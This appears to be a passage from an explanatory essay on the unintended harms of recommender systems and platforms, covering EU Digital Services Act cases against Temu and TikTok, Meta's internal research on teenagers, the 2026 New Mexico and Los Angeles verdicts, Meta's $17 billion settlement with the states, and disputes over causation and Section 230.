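- Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service.
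- It had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. When independent testers bought goods from the site, a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests.
- It hadn't properly assessed whether its recommender systems and its promotions by influencers could spread illegal products further.

Temu disagrees with the decision, as Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, reports.

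TikTok's case is closer to a second-order effect. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that features such as infinite scrolling put users into "autopilot mode" and breached the Digital Services Act. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the Commission added a preliminary finding about "rabbit holes", in which a user shows interest in subjects such as sadness or body image and the feed recommends more and more similar videos.

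In its 2025 report, TikTok acknowledged that repeated viewing of similar videos could harm people even if each video followed the rules. But it rated the whole category of risks from online engagement together, as "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them. Isola points out that TikTok based the lower rating partly on the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. That number can't show whether the safeguard against repetition works, because that safeguard deals with videos that don't break the rules. TikTok also didn't state in the report how much repetition it allows.

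These cases show that regulators are willing to examine the evidence behind an assessment, which gives companies a reason to collect better data. The process is also slow. The Commission opened its case against Temu in October 2024 and accepted the company's plan to correct its assessment two years later. *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the plan, under which Temu will use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work and has four months to produce an interim assessment. The cases don't yet show that assessments have reduced harm. The Commission has since made a preliminary finding that Temu's measures against illegal products are also inadequate.

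Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that meaningful reform needs binding design rules. For example, a rule against infinite scrolling would be easier to enforce than a duty to assess its risks. But lawmakers would then be the ones making assumptions about how people and companies will respond, and laws are usually harder to change than social media feeds.

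### Staged release and social resilience

A company can also release a system in stages and correct it as evidence comes in. In the worked example, releasing the new formula to 1% of users, then 5%, then 10% would reveal technical faults, but no publisher would have a reason to adapt until it reached 20%. The stages should probably therefore include a release to everyone in one region, which would give local publishers the full incentive to adapt while the rest of the world kept the old formula.

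A staged release works only if someone is watching for the right outcomes and has the authority to reverse the change. A team that has spent months on a launch will be tempted to explain away bad results, so it helps to decide in advance which results would stop the release. A risk assessment could supply that list, and the stages could then test its predictions. But four stages of three months each would delay a useful change by a year as well as a harmful one, and a competitor might not wait.

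Some harms will get past both assessments and stages, especially when the system comes from a company that uses neither. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, therefore want society to become better at coping with AI's effects. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on people and organisations than on what the technology can do. In their view, making AI systems behave as intended is only one of many defences society needs, and resilience is the most neglected. They also want institutions to reform.

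Earlier cases suggest measures that don't require anyone to predict exactly what the next AI system will do. Schools can test pupils without AI, employers can look at past work when cover letters stop being informative, and hospitals can check that doctors keep their skills. These measures also protect people against systems from companies that regulators can't reach.

A society's resilience is hard to judge before something goes wrong. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes using indicators to measure how vulnerable a country is to AI-related risks, how well it can cope with harm, and how well it can adapt. Such indicators are proxies, so a government that had to meet targets for them could improve its country's scores without making the country more resilient.

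Resilience may also be unfair, because it can shift the cost of a mistake from the company that made it to the people it affected. A school that rewrites its exams because of chatbots pays for the work itself, and poorer schools may be unable to afford it. Fines and taxes could shift some of the cost back to the companies, but only if someone can show which system caused the harm.

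## Whether the designers were ignorant or knew and went ahead

People inside a company sometimes know about harms that are hard to foresee from outside. The designers may have misjudged people, but the main alternative explanation is that they understood the harm and preferred growth. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct, because research and better tests help a company that was mistaken, while one that already knew needs a reason to act on its knowledge.

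### The argument from ignorance

The case for ignorance runs as follows:

1. A platform can observe what people do, but not whether it is good for them.
2. A platform that infers one from the other can be wrong, even if it cares only about its users.
3. Its usual tests measure the same behaviour, so they won't expose the mistake.
4. Such a platform can therefore harm people without knowing it.

The two-system model supports this argument because, in it, a platform run purely for its users' good still serves them badly. Harm alone is therefore not evidence of greed. This shows that a company can cause harm innocently, but not that any particular company did.

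One useful test is how a company responds when outsiders show it the problem. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm confirmed the racial bias that outsiders had found and worked with them to correct it, as we would expect from a company that had been mistaken. A company that knew all along would have learned nothing new, so we would expect it to change course only if the change cost little or the publicity was bad.

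### The argument from incentive

The rival argument also has several steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The people who made the decisions had good reason to think a feature was harming users.
2. They could have reduced the harm with a change that was available at the time.
3. The change would have cost the company growth or revenue.
4. They refused it for that reason.

Facebook's internal memos come close to supplying all four. Staff warned that the formula was spreading harmful posts, tested a correction, and recorded Zuckerberg's condition that it must not reduce the "meaningful social interaction" metric by much. Yet he may have believed that the metric measured what was good for users. If so, his refusal reflected a mistaken belief as well as an incentive.

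A lawsuit by the state of New Mexico produced similar evidence about teenagers. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes a series of internal Meta documents:

- According to several witnesses, a 2018 report described features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like".
- A May 2020 presentation, which drew on nearly 80 of the company's own studies, said that teenagers' attraction to novelty and reward made them "very vulnerable". A diagram in it linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent.
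- An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. It also found that 7.4% used the app at hours when most people would be losing sleep.
- A June 2023 presentation said that the ranking of teenagers' feeds depended especially heavily on engagement.

Some of Meta's staff clearly knew of the risk, and the 2020 diagram suggests they also knew that a gentler design would reduce use. The documents show less about who proposed which change and who refused it. Arvind Narayanan testified for the state that Meta could have asked users more often what they valued and measured value over longer periods. His testimony is evidence that alternatives existed, but not that an executive considered and rejected them.

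A company can also learn of a harm after launch. Instagram's recommender connects people who share interests, and its designers presumably didn't mean it to help adults find children to abuse. In June 2019, however, an internal study found that teenagers made up 26% of the people the recommender suggested to "groomers". In October 2020 an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the adult–minor connections that broke the rules. Even if nobody foresaw this effect at launch, it was no longer unanticipated once staff had measured it.

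Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" falls between ignorance and knowingly going ahead. It would explain why an executive intent on growth never asks how notifications affect teenagers' sleep. But if the executive learns how they affect sleep and sends them anyway, de Zwart would call this accepting an unwanted but anticipated effect.

### Reasons not to find out

Incentives can also lead a company to stay ignorant. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a feature harms teenagers, and a study would show whether it does. Removing the feature would cost $100 million. If the harm is later discovered, a court will order the company to pay $50 million if it didn't know, or $200 million if it knew and kept the feature.

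Without the study, the company keeps the feature and expects to pay 30% of $50 million, or $15 million. With the study, it removes the feature if the results are bad, because removal costs $100 million, which is less than the larger penalty. Its expected cost is then 30% of $100 million, or $30 million, so it saves money by skipping the study. The calculation changes if courts impose the larger penalty on companies that should have investigated.

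| Penalty for a company that didn't know | Expected cost without the study | Expected cost with the study |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $15 million | $30 million |
| $200 million | $60 million | $30 million |

Although the example leaves out the cost of the study and any concern for the teenagers, it suggests why punishing companies only for what they knew can discourage research. A witness in one social media trial testified that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach, according to the title of a video accompanying CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026). But Meta did carry out dozens of studies of teenagers. Those studies became evidence against it in court, and other companies may have concluded that it is safer to do fewer.

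A company's employees can also know about a problem without its executives hearing of it. If warnings have to pass through four managers and each passes on 70% of those they hear, only about 24% reach the executives. This can happen without anyone lying, because a manager whose target is daily users may think a finding too uncertain to mention. The executives may still be to blame for what they never heard, because they set the targets and decided who reports to whom.

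### Does the phrase excuse those responsible?

In *Unintended by Design*, Parvin and Pollock (2020) argue that calling consequences "unintended" helps people avoid responsibility. They describe a conversation between two academics about "smart cities", which use sensors and central control to manage traffic. One is delighted that ambulances will reach hospitals faster. The other raises mass surveillance, the risk of hacking and the long waits that patients will face when they arrive. The enthusiast ends the discussion by replying, "There are always unintended consequences."

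The colleague had just listed these problems, so all of them were foreseen. Parvin and Pollock think the phrase "unintended consequences" has come to cover effects that designers can anticipate but regard as somebody else's job. They call this the "angel trick" because the designer, like an angel carrying out God's orders, claims authority over one small task and no power over anything else. An engineer who says that ranking is their job and well-being is another team's would be doing the same. They also point out that people readily take credit for side effects that turn out well.

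One reply is that the fault lies in confusing "unintended" with "unanticipated". If the two are kept separate, calling a harm unintended excuses nobody, because we can still ask whether the company foresaw it or should have. Parvin and Pollock themselves trace the problem to this confusion. They also accept that outsiders can't know designers' intentions, and would rather challenge the claim that nobody could have anticipated the harm.

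Another reply is that the concept of unintended consequences helps people look for harm in advance. An article in Technology and Society describes them as part of the human condition and a frequent subject of systematic study. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021), published by an engineers' association, proposed giving designers simple frameworks for investigating them, with questions such as whether history offers a relevant analogy.

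If critics dropped the concept of unintended consequences and treated every harm as a choice, they might replace the executives and leave the faulty proxy in place. But Parvin and Pollock are right about how people often use the phrase, and a company that uses it should have to say what it knew and when.

### Two verdicts in March 2026

American courts have begun to examine what companies knew. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. The judge had told jurors to count the users under 18 who would have stayed away from the platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total.

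Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard further evidence without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may stop the pollution but not close the factory. The judge accepted the comparison and treated psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

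He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but he limited it to five years and reduced the sum because other companies shared responsibility. FOX Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* reports that he also imposed monthly limits on teenagers' use and tighter controls on adults who contact them. Meta said it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal.

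The judge was particularly critical of Meta's assumptions about its chatbots. The company had presented extensive evidence that teenagers evade its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people didn't use the chatbots as instructed. In his view, Meta should have expected malicious and mischievous use. That finding applies whether or not anyone at the company actually foresaw such use.

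On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

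In June the judge rejected requests by Meta and Google to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies filed notices of appeal in July. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

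In a second case, a Florida teenager settled with the other three companies, then dropped his claim against Meta days before trial (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).

### The settlement with the states

When dozens of states sued Meta in 2023, the New York Attorney General's office said the company "cannot credibly plead ignorance", according to AlterNet's *'Serious harms': 42 state AGs sue Meta*. A trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026 and lasted just over a week. Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on 26 August.

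Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Gulf News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that about 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and together paying a matching amount. A federal judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

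The table lists the main changes for users under 18, as described in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) and by the Georgia Consumer Protection Division (2026).

| Feature | What Meta agreed to |
|---|---|
| Daily use | A two-hour limit across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift |
| Long sessions | Pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes |
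| Night | A block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift |
| Notifications | None by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours |
| Social comparison | No visible counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery |
| Feed | An option to have one that isn't personalised |
| Age | Stronger checks to identify users under 18 and remove those under 13 |

An independent auditor will check that Meta complies. According to CyberInsider, the agreement also creates a research foundation, and Meta will give it data from users who consent. This could weaken the incentive not to look, because Meta would no longer be the only one deciding what to study. But teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who don't.

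The changes also rest on assumptions about people. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) quotes Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University, who called the optional feed a missed opportunity because few users change the defaults. She would have preferred letting users choose the subjects and people they see. The time limits avoid this problem because they apply unless a parent intervenes, but a teenager who reaches the limit can open another app. If rivals adopt similar terms, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

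### What a verdict or settlement establishes

A civil verdict means that a jury or judge found a claim more likely true than not. Whether it implies knowledge of the harm depends on the claim. Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, so a company can be negligent without knowing that it is causing harm. The Los Angeles finding of negligence is therefore compatible with ignorance. The punitive award is stronger evidence of knowledge, because California allows such awards only for malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include conscious disregard for others' safety.

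The New Mexico jury decided whether Meta had misled young people about risks, and the judge addressed whether its platforms had made them ill. He found that Meta had violated the state's nuisance statute, which applies only to someone who acts "knowingly", and concluded that Meta knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. That is a stronger finding about knowledge than the negligence verdict, but it doesn't mean Meta aimed to harm anyone. An appeal court could overturn either decision.

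The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) that the settlement resolves a lawsuit over "knowingly designing and deploying harmful features". In a press release quoted by GBH (2026), the Massachusetts attorney general said that Meta chose profits over young people's well-being. Despite the settlement's size, these remain allegations, because Meta admitted no wrongdoing and no jury ruled on them.

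Meta may have settled because it expected to lose, because it would rather pay $17 billion than risk an uncertain verdict, or because it wanted to keep more documents out of public view. Zuckerberg was due to testify. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media told Jackson that she would have preferred the trial to continue so the public could learn what Meta knew and when. India Currents notes that Meta faces further lawsuits from individuals and school districts, so some of that evidence may still emerge.

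### Social media and adolescent mental health

All these cases depend partly on a scientific dispute about how much of teenagers' distress social media causes. Few people doubt that many American teenagers are struggling. In New Mexico, major depressive episodes among young people more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23. Another measure, the share of high school students with persistent feelings of sadness or hopelessness, was only 16% higher in 2023 than in 2013.

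The psychologist Jean Twenge testified for the state that most studies that follow teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people who give it up or cut down in experiments become less lonely and depressed. The state also presented a 2023 survey of its high school students, in which those who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less.

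Zachary Ward, an expert in health statistics, used the survey and published research to estimate how many problems would disappear without social media:

| Group of young people in New Mexico | Share who would not have the problem without social media |
|---|---|
| Aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern | 21% |
| With symptoms of depression | 26% |
| With symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
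| In middle school with disordered eating | 40% |

By his estimate, one in ten of all children aged 11 to 17 has a mental health concern that social media caused.

Three experts for Meta, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testified that studies have not definitively shown that social media causes mental health problems. A fourth, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's analysis. The judge found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete and thought the other three had applied too strict a standard to the evidence. He also accepted that poverty, abuse, violence and other conditions contribute to the crisis.

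Estimates like Ward's are sensitive to assumptions about cause. A standard formula for the share of cases that an exposure causes is:

share = p × (R − 1) / (1 + p × (R − 1))

Here p is the proportion of people exposed and R is how many times as likely the exposure makes the problem. If half of teenagers are heavy users and heavy use makes depression 1.5 times as likely, it causes 20% of cases. If half of that extra risk is due to something else, such as trouble at home that leads teenagers to spend more time online, R falls to 1.25 and the share to 11%. If the link exists only because depressed teenagers use social media more, the share is zero. Ward adjusted for other causes that the survey recorded, but no survey records them all.

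Experiments deal better with this problem, but they could miss a benefit of leaving Instagram that would appear if a teenager's friends left too. They could also exaggerate the benefit, because participants know they have given something up and may expect to feel better.

The evidence therefore makes harm to some teenagers plausible, but leaves the total uncertain. Ward's figures also cover all social media. In a 2024 survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Even if his estimates are right, they don't show how much of the harm comes from Meta, or how much would remain if its apps had no autoplay or engagement ranking.

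### Liability for design and free speech

Even some of Meta's critics think the verdicts were a mistake. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs avoided it by suing over features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that the harm from these features can't be separated from the content. He reasons that if every video on Instagram showed paint drying, the same features would addict nobody, so the harm must come from the content. Every website, however small, decides how to display what its users post, and Masnick fears that lawyers could now sue any of them over those decisions.

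Design can change people's behavior even when the content stays the same, though the paint example shows that it has no effect without appealing content. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, a tool for setting time limits reduced use by 16% without removing any posts. Courts have also found some designs dangerous in themselves. The New Mexico judge cited a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed, which plaintiffs said encouraged reckless driving.

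Ranking is a harder case, because deciding what to show first resembles an editor's decision. The judge partly accepted this concern. He ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the state's claim, but he did not restrict endless scrolling or autoplay. Doing so might have violated Section 230 or the constitutional right to free speech, and would have put Meta at an unfair disadvantage to its rivals. He thought such rules should come from legislators or the executive and cover the whole industry.

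The settlement largely avoids the constitutional question because Meta agreed to its terms. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that users who lose access to content may have no legal way to challenge the loss. She worries that age checks will require Meta to collect more data about everyone, and that limits on sexual content could block material about LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health.

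Courts could protect small websites by holding companies liable only if they had internal evidence of harm, since small sites rarely do the research that would produce it. But that rule would also reward large companies for not doing that research.
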